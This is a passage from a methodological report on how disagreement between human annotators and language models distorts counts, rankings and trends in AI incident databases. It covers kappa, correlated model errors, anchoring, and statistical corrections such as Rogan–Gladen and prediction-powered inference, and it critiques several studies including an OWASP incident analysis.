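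Some studies also hold people and models to different standards. The MIT pilot and *The Quiet Path* compare people with each other but compare the model with the people's consensus, which usually contains fewer errors than one person's labels. Suppose two people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. They agree on 68% of records. If they then discuss their disagreements and always choose the right answer, their consensus is correct 96% of the time. A model that is right only 70% of the time would also match that consensus on 68% of records, so it would appear to perform as well as a person while making 50% more errors. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* avoids this problem by comparing the model with each person separately.

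A model's kappa can exceed the kappa between human annotators. In *The Quiet Path*, the model's initial kappa of 0.76 fell short of the researchers' target, so they refined the prompt and ran it again on the same 100 incidents. The model's kappa rose to 0.97, compared with 0.89 between the two researchers, though the gain might be smaller on a fresh sample.

### Errors that people and models share

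A model and a person can agree because both read the same faulty text. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the annotators and the model labelled lists of responses that the model had extracted earlier, not the original articles, and they saw the names of the categories but not the definitions. When another model checked 375 extracted statements against the articles, it judged 86.7% to be faithful. Most of the others had dropped a source's hedging or attribution. If an article attributed a claim to a company and the list stated it as fact, the annotators and the model would all start from the same mistake.

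One record in that study is about ChatGPT falsely describing a Norwegian man as a murderer. The model labelled it as a case where somebody restricted the system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of its own news summary tool. An annotator who saw only the extracted list might not know which system the incident concerned and could easily agree with the label.

Adding more models doesn't solve this. Ibrahim and colleagues required three models to agree, but gave all three the same prompt and only the AIID's title and short description of each incident. In the Kenwood case, that description omits the officials' check.

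Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three models vote on how to label 6,639 incidents, using 20 categories of security risk. People then checked samples of the labels. About 93% were correct for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. Only 13% were correct for weaknesses in the databases that models search by meaning, because the models confused these weaknesses with poisoned data. Four frontier models did no better than the study's baseline, so clearer boundaries between categories may help more than a stronger model.

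The same scheme may work worse on news stories than on security advisories. All 323 direct checks of whether labels were correct came from the advisories, and none came from the 342 news-based records of AI harm. The models reproduced only 26% of the labels on a separate set of 46 incidents that other experts had curated.

### Anchoring on the model's answer

People who see a suggested label tend to stay close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. A person reviewing machine labels may therefore approve a label they would not have chosen themselves, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

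Jaworski and Sutton's annotator first labelled the passages alone, then reviewed every disagreement with the model. This corrected some omissions, because the model often assigned valid labels that the annotator had missed. But nobody reviewed the passages where the two agreed, so any shared mistakes stayed in the reference sample. The review could also have shifted the annotator's labels towards the model's, and there was no second annotator whose labels could reveal this.

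Lambros and Wilson used a better procedure for 1,200 incidents. Their reviewer recorded a label from the text alone, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision. Designers who store both labels can measure how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the votes. They can learn whether those changes are improvements by having a second person label the same records without seeing the votes. They could also show reviewers a few deliberately wrong suggestions and count how many they accept.

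### A stable model can still be wrong

The MIT pilot also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, repeating its labels 94% of the time on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 69% of the time. Yet Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that most clearly exceeded the reviewers' agreement on severity, so a model's consistency across runs doesn't show whether its labels are correct.

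A model that misclassifies an incident will probably make the same error on a second run. Settings that reduce randomness make this more likely without making the answer more accurate. Consistency between runs still matters, because an unstable model can change a published count when nothing else has changed. It belongs under its own heading in a reliability report, separate from agreement with human annotators.

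### What to fix and record

The instructions, the model and the text all affect a label, so a database should keep them the same within a reporting period and store the following with each label:

- **The exact model version and settings.** In 2025 the tracker used "the latest version" of Claude Sonnet, so an update by Anthropic could have changed the labels. The software in *A pragmatic classification framework* logs the exact model name for every run.
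- **The full prompt.** A sentence added to a prompt can change a label as much as a new rule in a codebook can.
- **The codebook version.** The MIT AI Risk Initiative listed ten categories of harm in May 2026 and 13 in December.
- **The source text that the model read.** The monitoring software normally uses the AIID's title, description and named parties. It can add the first 4,000 characters of one report, but a crucial fact may come later or in another report.
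- **The original output and any human correction.** Without both, nobody can calculate how often reviewers overruled the model.

Database maintainers should test a revised prompt, like a revised codebook, on fresh incidents. Whenever the model, prompt or codebook changes, they should also run the old and new versions on the same reference sample before relabelling the database.

### Which tasks to give to models

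The evidence best supports using models to search large collections. Jaworski and Sutton's model found between 91% and 97% of the passages in each main group, such as those that mentioned an AI risk. But only 57% of the passages it labelled as describing a company's use of AI actually did. A person can remove such false positives by checking the passages the model selects, and can estimate how many it misses by checking a random sample of the rest.

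The division of work below follows from where models and people had trouble. The studies didn't test every row directly.

| Task | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible incidents | Screens all the articles | Check what it keeps and a sample of what it discards |
| Country, sector and broad risk domain | Gives the first label | Check a random sample |
| Types of harm | Suggests yes or no for each, with a supporting passage | Review intangible harms, rare categories and unclear cases |
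| Severity | Extracts deaths, injuries and losses | Verify the figures and set the rule for combining them |
| Cause and intent | Collects the relevant passages | Choose the label |
| Reference sample | Labels it separately | Label it without seeing the model's answers |

Numbers extracted by a language model need particular care. The monitoring software estimated that its 12 full matches to the chatbot question for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Six of the matches concerned individual people, while others were broad accounts of many users. The published kappas measure agreement on whether each incident matched the question, not the accuracy of these estimates. Non-English articles also deserve extra checks, because the extraction errors in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* were concentrated in them.

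A model can also serve as a second annotator, with people reviewing the records where it disagrees with the first annotator. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the records where the two agree, to catch errors that both made. The tracker's confidence ratings could help choose records for review, but only if low confidence predicts mistakes in a reference sample.

A random check of a model's labels will include few from rare categories, so people should check every label in rare categories that are also serious. Jaworski and Sutton found that all 40 passages in their validation sample that the model had labelled as describing actual harm were false positives. They then reviewed every such label in the full collection by hand and found that only seven of 9,821 annual reports disclosed harm.

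## How does disagreement distort counts, rankings and trends?

Annotators sometimes miss an injury and sometimes record one that didn't happen. These mistakes cancel out in the totals only when injuries occur at one particular frequency. Most categories in an incident database are rarer or more common than that, so their published figures are off by an amount that depends on both the number and the kind of mistakes.

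### From the true share to the published share

Two rates describe how accurately annotators apply a category. Sensitivity is the share of its true members that they label as such, and specificity is the share of non-members that they correctly leave out. The published share is made up of the true members they found and the non-members they wrongly added:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

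Suppose sensitivity is 0.80, specificity is 0.95, and 50 of 1,000 incidents involved an injury. The annotators find 40 of the 50 but also wrongly mark 5% of the other 950, or about 48. They report an injury in about 8.8% of incidents when the true rate is 5%, and more than half of the records they marked are wrong.

| True share | Correctly found | Wrongly added | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
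| 5% | 4.00% | 4.75% | 8.75% |
| 10% | 8.00% | 4.50% | 12.50% |
| 20% | 16.00% | 4.00% | 20.00% |
| 40% | 32.00% | 3.00% | 35.00% |

The same annotators overcount a rare category and undercount a common one. Wrong inclusions and wrong omissions balance only when 20% of records truly belong in the category, and even then a fifth of the records placed in it don't belong there.

Labeling errors also make changes look smaller. A true doubling from 5% to 10% appears as a rise from 8.75% to 12.5%, an increase of 43%, because the share of incidents wrongly counted as injuries stays almost constant. Readers of the published figures would overestimate how common injuries are and underestimate how fast they are growing.

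Specificity matters most for rare categories. If better instructions raised specificity from 0.95 to 0.99, the true share of 5% would appear as 4.95%. If they instead raised sensitivity from 0.80 to 1.00, annotators would find every injury, but the share would appear as 9.75%, further from the truth than before.

### Why kappa does not reveal the bias

In this invented example, three annotators each label the same 1,000 records, of which 100 truly belong to a category.

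| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 80 | 100 | 66 |
| Records wrongly added | 20 | 48 | 0 |
| Published count | 100 | 148 | 66 |
| Raw agreement with the truth | 96.0% | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Kappa with the truth | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

A's count is correct, B's is 48% too high and C's is 34% too low, but all three have the same kappa. This can happen because missed cases and false additions both lower kappa but offset each other in a count. A reliability report should therefore give the number of each.

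Two people who both had B's habits and added the same 48 records would even have a kappa of 1.00 with each other.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, ran a simulation to show why the type of disagreement matters. They created 3,000 records with known labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the records. They then scored the network on the remaining 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels. When the mistakes were random, they had little effect on what the network learned, and it scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated annotators overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score against the corrupted labels could overstate its accuracy. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a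 kappa above 0.8. The same could happen with a classifier trained on an incident database's old labels.

Patterns in the disagreements can help distinguish carelessness from different thresholds. For a yes-or-no question, a simple check is to count how many of the disputed records each annotator marked yes. If two annotators disagree on 60 records and each says yes in about 30, they may be careless. If one of them says yes in 50, they probably have different thresholds. This check can't find a habit that both annotators share, because a shared habit causes no disagreement.

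### How categories swap places in a ranking

When a scheme has more than two categories, a record that annotators wrongly leave out of one category usually ends up in a similar one. The published count for each category is the number of records correctly placed in it plus the number that belong in other categories. In the next hypothetical example, annotators label a fifth of misuse cases as inadequate oversight but rarely label inadequate oversight cases as misuse.

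| True cause | True count | Labelled misuse | Labelled oversight | Labelled system error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 400 | 320 | 80 | 0 |
| Inadequate oversight | 320 | 16 | 304 | 0 |
| System error | 280 | 0 | 0 | 280 |
| **Published count** | | **336** | **384** | **280** |

Misuse is the most common cause, but oversight ranks first in the published results. The annotators labelled 90% of the records correctly, and their kappa against the true labels is 0.86, which would pass every commonly used threshold. The combined total for misuse and oversight is correct because every mistake swapped one of these causes for the other. When a pilot shows that annotators confuse two categories, the combined total is safer to publish than the ranking of the two. This applies to contextual norm violations and noncompliance in Jiao and colleagues' data.

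### Tables of harm by cause, and regressions

Users often want to know how two facets relate, for example whether system errors injure people more often than misuse does. Suppose there are 500 incidents of each kind, and injuries occur in 30% of the system errors and 10% of the misuse cases. If annotators swap the cause in a random fifth of each group, the published rates become 26% and 14%. System errors then appear less than twice as likely as misuse to injure someone, when they are three times as likely.

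Random mistakes like these weaken a relationship between two facets, but mistakes in one facet that depend on the other can create a relationship that doesn't exist. Suppose the true injury rate is 20% for both misuse and system errors, and the annotators' only mistake is to label a fifth of the system errors that injured someone as misuse, because they look harder for a person to blame when somebody was hurt. Only 20 labels in 1,000 are wrong, but the published injury rate is now 23% for misuse and 17% for system errors, and the gap would be statistically significant by the usual test.

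*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) gives a real example of how labelling errors can bias a regression, which estimates how each of several factors relates to an outcome while holding the others constant. It uses 448,000 comments from news sites that people had labelled as toxic or not, and that Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, had also labelled. Perspective was 92% accurate, but was more likely to wrongly mark a comment as toxic if the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity.

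That was enough to change the results of two regressions. Comments with more likes seemed slightly less toxic with Perspective's labels, but not with the human labels. When the researchers instead used toxicity and likes to predict whether a comment disclosed an identity, Perspective's labels obscured a direct link between likes and disclosure. An incident database would have the same problem if a model was more likely to detect psychological harm when the victim was a child, and an analyst then used its labels to test whether children suffer more of it.

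Wrong labels can exaggerate an effect or reverse its direction. Many researchers believe they can only weaken it, so that any effect found must be real. TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that this holds for random mistakes in the simplest regressions, which have a single explanatory factor. With more factors, or with a yes-or-no outcome, even random mistakes can exaggerate an effect. In one of their simulations, a 74% accurate classifier whose mistakes depended on the outcome reversed the direction of the effect. They also reviewed 48 studies that used classifiers. Most reported accuracy measures and 90% published simple statistics such as proportions, but only one corrected its results for misclassification.

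Language models cause similar errors. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the most capable models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, more often by missing a real effect than by finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models, and it was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, since more capable models did in this study. But the risk did not correlate with human annotators' agreement on the task, so a designer can't assume that a facet is safe to analyse with model labels because people label it consistently.

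Baumann and colleagues also tested what a dishonest analyst could do by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. At least one combination produced a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. An analyst who tries several prompts in good faith and keeps the one with the most sensible-looking trend could also report a false effect, which is a good reason to settle on the model and prompt before looking at the results.

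### Artificial trends

When labelling bias changes from one year to the next, it can look like a change in the incidents themselves. If annotator A in the first example labelled the 2025 records and B labelled the 2026 records, the count would rise from 100 to 148 with no additional cases. Each annotator's kappa would still look normal.

A new codebook rule can have the same effect. Suppose a loosely worded example lowers specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 in a category with a true share of 5%. The published share rises from 8.75% to 10.65%, an apparent increase of 22%. Even when a new rule is an improvement, such as one that settles whether pointing a gun at somebody counts as physical harm, the count jumps in the year designers adopt it.

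The OECD's monitor labelled records with traditional machine learning until November 2024 and has used language models since. According to its methodology page, the OECD is relabelling the older records with language models to make them consistent. Until it finishes, any chart that spans November 2024 partly compares two methods.

Small changes in screening accuracy can greatly change the daily count, because the software examines about 1,000 events a day and keeps roughly ten (the same page also gives an average of 30). Suppose ten of the 1,000 qualify and the models find nine. If the models also let through 1% of the other 990, the monitor gains about 19 records that day. If an updated model lets through 2%, the monitor gains about 29, so a drop of one percentage point in specificity raises the daily count by about half.

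The instructions also seem to have changed since the OECD wrote its methodology page, which lists three classes: incidents, hazards and unrelated events. In December 2026, the machine-written justifications on the OECD's monitor also included the terms "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". If the models previously classified some follow-up stories as incidents and now classify them as complementary information, that change alone would lower the number of incidents.

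Keeping the codebook the same can also distort trends. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on AI techniques and written before transformers (the design behind today's language models) would now put most incidents under "other". A chart of that category would show steep growth without showing which techniques were involved.

### What majority votes and adjudication can remove

Majority voting works well when annotators make independent mistakes. If three such annotators are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. But if all three judge harm from the headline, they miss the same injuries, and voting doesn't correct the error.

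Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87%. A vote among its 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

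Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of nine models is really worth. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as the truth. The calculation uses the average correlation between the models' mistakes, which was 0.39:

effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

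Nine models therefore provided about 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation no number of models could provide more than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the panel could have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some items are ambiguous, so a few of the "mistakes" may be reasonable readings, but even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

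The shared mistakes were also skewed toward "contradiction". On items that all nine models got wrong, that answer accounted for 51% of the mistakes, although only 16.5% of all items were contradictions. A database that counted the panel's answers would overcount contradictions, and the panel's unanimous votes would make the count look reliable.

Human panels did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, by a rougher estimate that treats the annotators as interchangeable. Of the model combinations tested in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), mixes of leading commercial models and openly available ones gave the most independent information. In the OECD's vote among articles, the same models label every article, so the vote can correct for one misleading article but not for errors the models make repeatedly.

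Adjudication has a similar limit, because the reviewer usually sees only the records on which the annotators disagreed. Suppose two annotators each miss 20 of 100 injuries. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss about four of the same injuries, and a perfect reviewer brings the total to about 96. If they both miss the same 15, the reviewer never sees those and the total reaches only 85. The reviewer's threshold also affects the total, as it did for repetition and stalling in Luan and colleagues' study.

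### What perfect labels would leave

Even if every label were correct, a count of incidents would not measure how dangerous AI is. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* separates three things that a raw count mixes together: how likely people are to notice and report a harm, how much people use the systems (exposure), and how often each use causes harm. As a formula:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms that reach the database

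The number of recorded incidents can triple even as a technology becomes safer to use. This happens if, for example, use triples, the number of harms per use halves, and journalists report twice the share of those harms.

For the question about chatbots and self-harm, the framework's estimates and the databases give very different pictures of the same year.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
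| Matching records in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching records in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases among those OECD records | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations where users sought support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

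Most of the OECD matches were duplicates or general stories about chatbots and self-harm. The estimates are also rough, because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. The 60% is probably too high for ordinary conversations, since OpenAI measured harmful responses in conversations it described as challenging. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave a 59% probability to their conclusion that exposure grew while harm per conversation fell, and about 10% to both having risen. The remaining 32% covers outcomes too close to call. Still, nobody could have learned from either database that harm per conversation may have fallen.

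The framework relies on trends partly because stable biases cancel out when the measurement method stays fixed. This holds for biases that multiply the count. If a database captures 10% of harms in both years, or annotators find 80% of the true cases in both, the count still doubles when the harms double. False positives don't cancel out, because they come from records outside the category. This is why the doubling from 5% to 10% appeared as a 43% rise even though sensitivity and specificity never changed.

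Uneven reporting also distorts rankings. Before an incident enters a database, somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. In an invented example, a chatbot's shocking reply to an American user has a 90% chance of passing each of these six steps, or 53% overall. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has a 70% chance at each step, or 12% overall. The credit-scoring harm could then be twice as common and still appear less than half as often.

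Collection effort also varies from year to year. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a dip in the AIID's 2022 reports to limited data collection, not to fewer incidents. TIME later used the same database to report that incidents had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Unless editors have since filled the gap, that trend starts from an artificially low year. If the 2022 count was a fifth too low, the underlying growth was about 34% a year.

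Dividing incidents by all news about AI helps check whether a rise in incidents only reflects growing press coverage. The OECD (2026) reported at a conference in January that incidents were increasing in number but stable as a share of all the AI events it detected, and by December it reported on its website that the share had fallen. This share doesn't measure harm per use, because a wave of stories about AI companies' share prices would lower it without making any system safer. The numerator is also a problem because the monitor collects warnings as well as incidents. Its hazards from 1 December 2026 include a credit-rating agency's stress test and a forecast that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse.

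The OECD tracks each of its 14 themes as a share of coverage, which can also fall while the problem grows. If 100 of 500 incidents involve privacy one year and 150 of 1,000 do the next, privacy's share drops from 20% to 15% even though privacy incidents rose by 50%.

Labelling errors and reporting gaps call for different evidence. Relabelling old records can test whether a new annotator or model caused a trend. It cannot recover incidents that nobody reported, and for harms as private as those in the chatbot case, the framework recommends surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

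## Can the distorted statistics be corrected?

Analysts can correct a published share for labelling errors if they know how often annotators make each kind of mistake. Epidemiologists have long done this for imperfect medical tests, and the calculation is short. Accurate estimates of the error rates are much harder to get, because someone has to determine the correct labels for a sample of records that resembles the rest of the database.

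### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The simplest method dates from 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by taking the formula for the observed share and solving it for the true one:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier injury example, sensitivity was 0.80, specificity was 0.95 and the published share was 8.75%. The correction gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 5%, which is the true share. The subtraction removes the 5% of records that annotators would mark even if there were no injuries, and the division makes up for the injuries they miss.

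The corrected figure is less precise than the published one. With 1,000 records, its 95% interval runs from about 2.7% to 7.3%, even if the analyst knows both error rates exactly. The uncorrected interval is narrower, from 7.0% to 10.5%, but it excludes the true share. A small error in the assumed specificity can also change the corrected figure substantially. If specificity is actually 0.93, the same published 8.75% corresponds to a true share of only 2.4%.

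Analysts seldom know the error rates exactly. Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive. The correction lowers the share from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no infections to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which an earlier study estimated from only 32 people without HIV. Many published intervals would leave out this uncertainty. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, most of the usual formulas treat the error rates as known, and Rogan and Gladen's own interval, which doesn't, performs poorly. Edwards and colleagues suggest bootstrapping both the main data and the reference sample.

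The correction can also give impossible answers. If annotators with a specificity of 0.95 mark only 4% of records, the corrected share is −1.3%, which suggests that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. The correction also can't recover the true share of a category that annotators never use, because the formula then gives zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case, in which an automatic checker flagged no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23.

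### Borrowed error rates

Error rates measured once and reused every year can produce misleading corrections, because the rates change as annotators improve. Suppose the true share of injuries rises from 5% to 6%, while better training raises specificity from 0.95 to 0.97. The published share falls to 7.6%, and an analyst who still uses the old specificity gets a corrected share of 3.5%, so a real increase looks like a large fall.

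In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this kind of reversal in real data. Two language models answered biology questions, and other models graded the answers. Analysts who applied one set of error rates to both models' answers could get a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends checking the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, separately for each group in the comparison. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. For one grader, it was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error in the numerator about elevenfold.

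For an incident database, the groups could be years, languages, sectors or types of source. If error rates differ between groups, each group needs its own reference records.

### Corrections for many categories

When a facet has more than two categories, the analyst needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often annotators give each label to records that truly belong in each category. In the earlier ranking example, annotators labelled 20% of misuse cases as inadequate oversight and 5% of oversight cases as misuse. They published 336 cases of misuse and 384 of oversight, which gives two equations:

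336 = 0.80 × misuse + 0.05 × oversight

384 = 0.20 × misuse + 0.95 × oversight

Solving these equations gives 400 cases of misuse and 320 of oversight, so misuse returns to first place. Statisticians call this inverting the matrix. The result depends on accurate error rates. If annotators mislabel 10% of misuse cases instead of 20%, the same counts imply 353 cases of misuse and 367 of oversight, which puts oversight first again. If annotators split both categories evenly between the two labels, the equations have no unique solution, because any mixture of cases would produce the same counts. Long lists of categories also need a lot of reference data, since a scheme with 20 categories has 380 separate error rates to estimate.

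*Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a correction can change statistics. In many countries, software infers causes of death from interviews with caregivers. The researchers compared these causes with those assigned by expert panels that had tissue samples and laboratory results. Depending on the program, the software correctly identified only 12% to 22% of newborn deaths from sepsis, meningitis and other infections. When the researchers combined three programs and corrected the data for Mozambique, the estimated share of newborn deaths from these infections rose from 26% to 58% (95% interval: 47% to 68%).

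The correction assumes that the software makes the same mistakes in the main data as in the reference deaths, which nobody can check without reference answers for the main data. One program's sensitivity to these infections ranged from 6% in South Africa to 31% in Kenya, so Pramanik and colleagues estimated a separate matrix for each country.

Another method uses the share of each label that is correct. In the injury example, about 46% of the records marked as injuries are correct, and about 1.1% of the others are missed injuries. Applying those percentages to the two groups also gives 5%. But the percentages depend on how common injuries are. If the true share doubles to 10%, the published share becomes 12.5%, and applying the old percentages gives an estimate of 6.7%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 10%, as long as sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

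Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021) studied this choice for Statistics Netherlands in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*. When the reference sample is drawn at random from the same period, the method based on correct shares has the smaller average error. In later periods it is biased, and a larger old sample doesn't help. They advise against using it for time series without new reference labels in each period.

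### Estimating errors without known answers

Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 that needs no reference sample. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the method as two steps that software repeats. The software first uses its current estimate of each annotator's error rates to calculate how likely each category is for each record. It then uses those probabilities in place of known answers to re-estimate the error rates. An annotator who often disagrees with the others gets less weight in the next round.

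For a yes-or-no question, the method needs at least three annotators. With two, it has to estimate five unknowns (the true share and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity) from only three independent frequencies. Many of the AI incident studies had two annotators, so they couldn't have used the method without further assumptions.

In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the method recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote did. But the annotators in that test were simulated, and they made mistakes independently of one another, as the method assumes.

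The method gives wrong estimates when annotators make the same mistakes. If 20 of 100 records involve an injury and three annotators all find the same 8, the method estimates that 8% of records involve an injury and that all three annotators are perfect. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three annotators, two of whom tend to make the same mistakes. In this case, a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even when it has each annotator's true error rates, because it treats the two annotators' agreement as two independent opinions.

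Dawid and Skene also assumed that each record has one true category. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that this assumption erases real differences of opinion. In the Kenwood case, the method would treat either "loss of liberty" or "psychological harm" as an error.

### Combining many cheap labels with a careful sample

Using a random reference sample from the same database avoids most of these assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that combines such a sample with machine labels for the rest of the database and requires no assumptions about the machine's errors.

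Suppose experts carefully label 400 random records and find 20 injuries. The ordinary annotators had found 16 of these and wrongly marked 19 other records, so they marked 35 in total, 15 too many. That excess is 3.75% of the sample. Subtracting it from the published injury rate of 8.75% gives a corrected rate of 5%.

Several methods give the same estimate here but different intervals. The table assumes 1,000 records with ordinary labels and a separate sample of 400 with careful labels. It uses large-sample formulas, which are rough with only 20 injuries.

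| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.75% | 7.0% to 10.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates known exactly | 5% | 2.7% to 7.3% |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from the 400 records | 5% | 1.2% to 8.8% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5% | 2.1% to 7.9% |
| Careful sample alone | 5% | 2.9% to 7.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 5% | 3.1% to 6.9% |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The tuned version is also more precise than the careful sample alone, because it gives the ordinary labels less weight when they are less informative.

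The gain is small, though. Even with millions of ordinary labels, the tuned interval would narrow only to about 3.3% to 6.7%, which 600 careful labels would give alone. For a rare harm that annotators recognise this poorly, a larger reference sample helps more than extra machine labels.

Choosing the reference records well also helps. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning, which allows some records to have a higher chance of selection than others. Software predicts the expert label for every record. For each record an expert has checked, the analyst takes the expert's label minus the prediction, divides it by the record's chance of selection, and adds the result to the prediction. If experts check one in ten of the records marked "no injury", each missed injury they find therefore counts for about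 ten. In a very large database, splitting the same 400 expert labels between 125 records marked as injuries and 275 others would narrow the interval to about 3.6% to 6.4%.

The corrected values can also be used in a regression. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time, and their method corrected this. The method requires every record to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If an editor picks interesting cases by hand, this condition isn't met, and no formula can correct for that afterwards.

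The method also assumes that the expert labels are right. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated what happens when they aren't, setting the true size of an effect at 1. Analyses that treated the machine labels, one coder's labels or the majority vote of two coders as correct underestimated the effect by 0.41 to 0.85, and none of their 95% intervals contained the true value. The majority vote failed because both coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult records.

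Chew and Williams recommend sending an expert most of the records on which annotators disagree, along with a random share of those on which they agree. In the earlier example, two annotators missed the same 15 injuries. A random tenth of the agreed records would include one or two of these, and each would count as ten. The database has to store each record's chance of being sent to the expert. This method doesn't correct any bias in the expert's own judgement.

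### The OWASP incident analysis

Lambros and Wilson made the most ambitious attempt to correct incident counts. They lead the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks in software built on large language models. Practitioners vote on the ranking. Before the new edition came out in August 2026, Lambros and Wilson compared the vote with 6,639 labelled incidents. They adjusted each category's count for labelling errors using a Bayesian model, which starts from assumptions about unknown quantities and updates them with data.

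They measured two things. Precision is the share of a category's labels that are correct, and it ranged from 93% down to 13%. Recall is another name for sensitivity. One person adjudicated 1,200 records to provide the right answers. If both rates are accurate, the correction for a category is:

corrected count = number of labels × precision / recall

Correcting for low precision lowers a category's count. Lambros and Wilson write the opposite, that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise. If 100 records carry a label and only 13% of the labels are right, removing the false positives leaves 13. The corrected count can exceed 100 only if recall is below 13%, which means there are more missed cases than false positives. Elsewhere they correctly describe the effect of moderate false positives as a "downward nudge", so the error may be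 only in the explanation, but a reader who followed it would expect the worst-measured risks to be undercounted.

Some upward corrections come from assumptions. Nobody measured precision for the 342 incidents taken from news reports, or recall for 16 of the 20 categories. The model starts from an average precision of 50% and an average recall of about 1%, so ten labels imply about 500 true cases. The assumed recall ranges from about 0.03% to 3.6%, which means the implied number of cases can vary more than a hundredfold. This assumption inflates the counts, although Lambros and Wilson call it conservative. Misinformation ranks second in the incident data largely because of news reports, and if it is one of those 16 categories, the assumption may affect its rank as much as the incidents do.

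The analysis's two descriptions of "out of scope" incidents are harder to reconcile. In one, the vote among three language models places 2,394 of the 6,639 incidents outside all 20 categories. In the other, the classifier behind the ranking never uses "out of scope", although about 38% of the adjudicated records belong there. These descriptions can't both be true of the same labels. The most likely explanation is that there were two classifiers, the three-model vote and a separate baseline. If the baseline produced the counts but Lambros and Wilson measured the precision of the vote, they corrected one classifier's counts with the other's error rates.

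The same confusion affects the finding that four "frontier" models did no better than the baseline. Three of the four are the models that voted on the labels, and all four date from 2024 or 2025, so the finding is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

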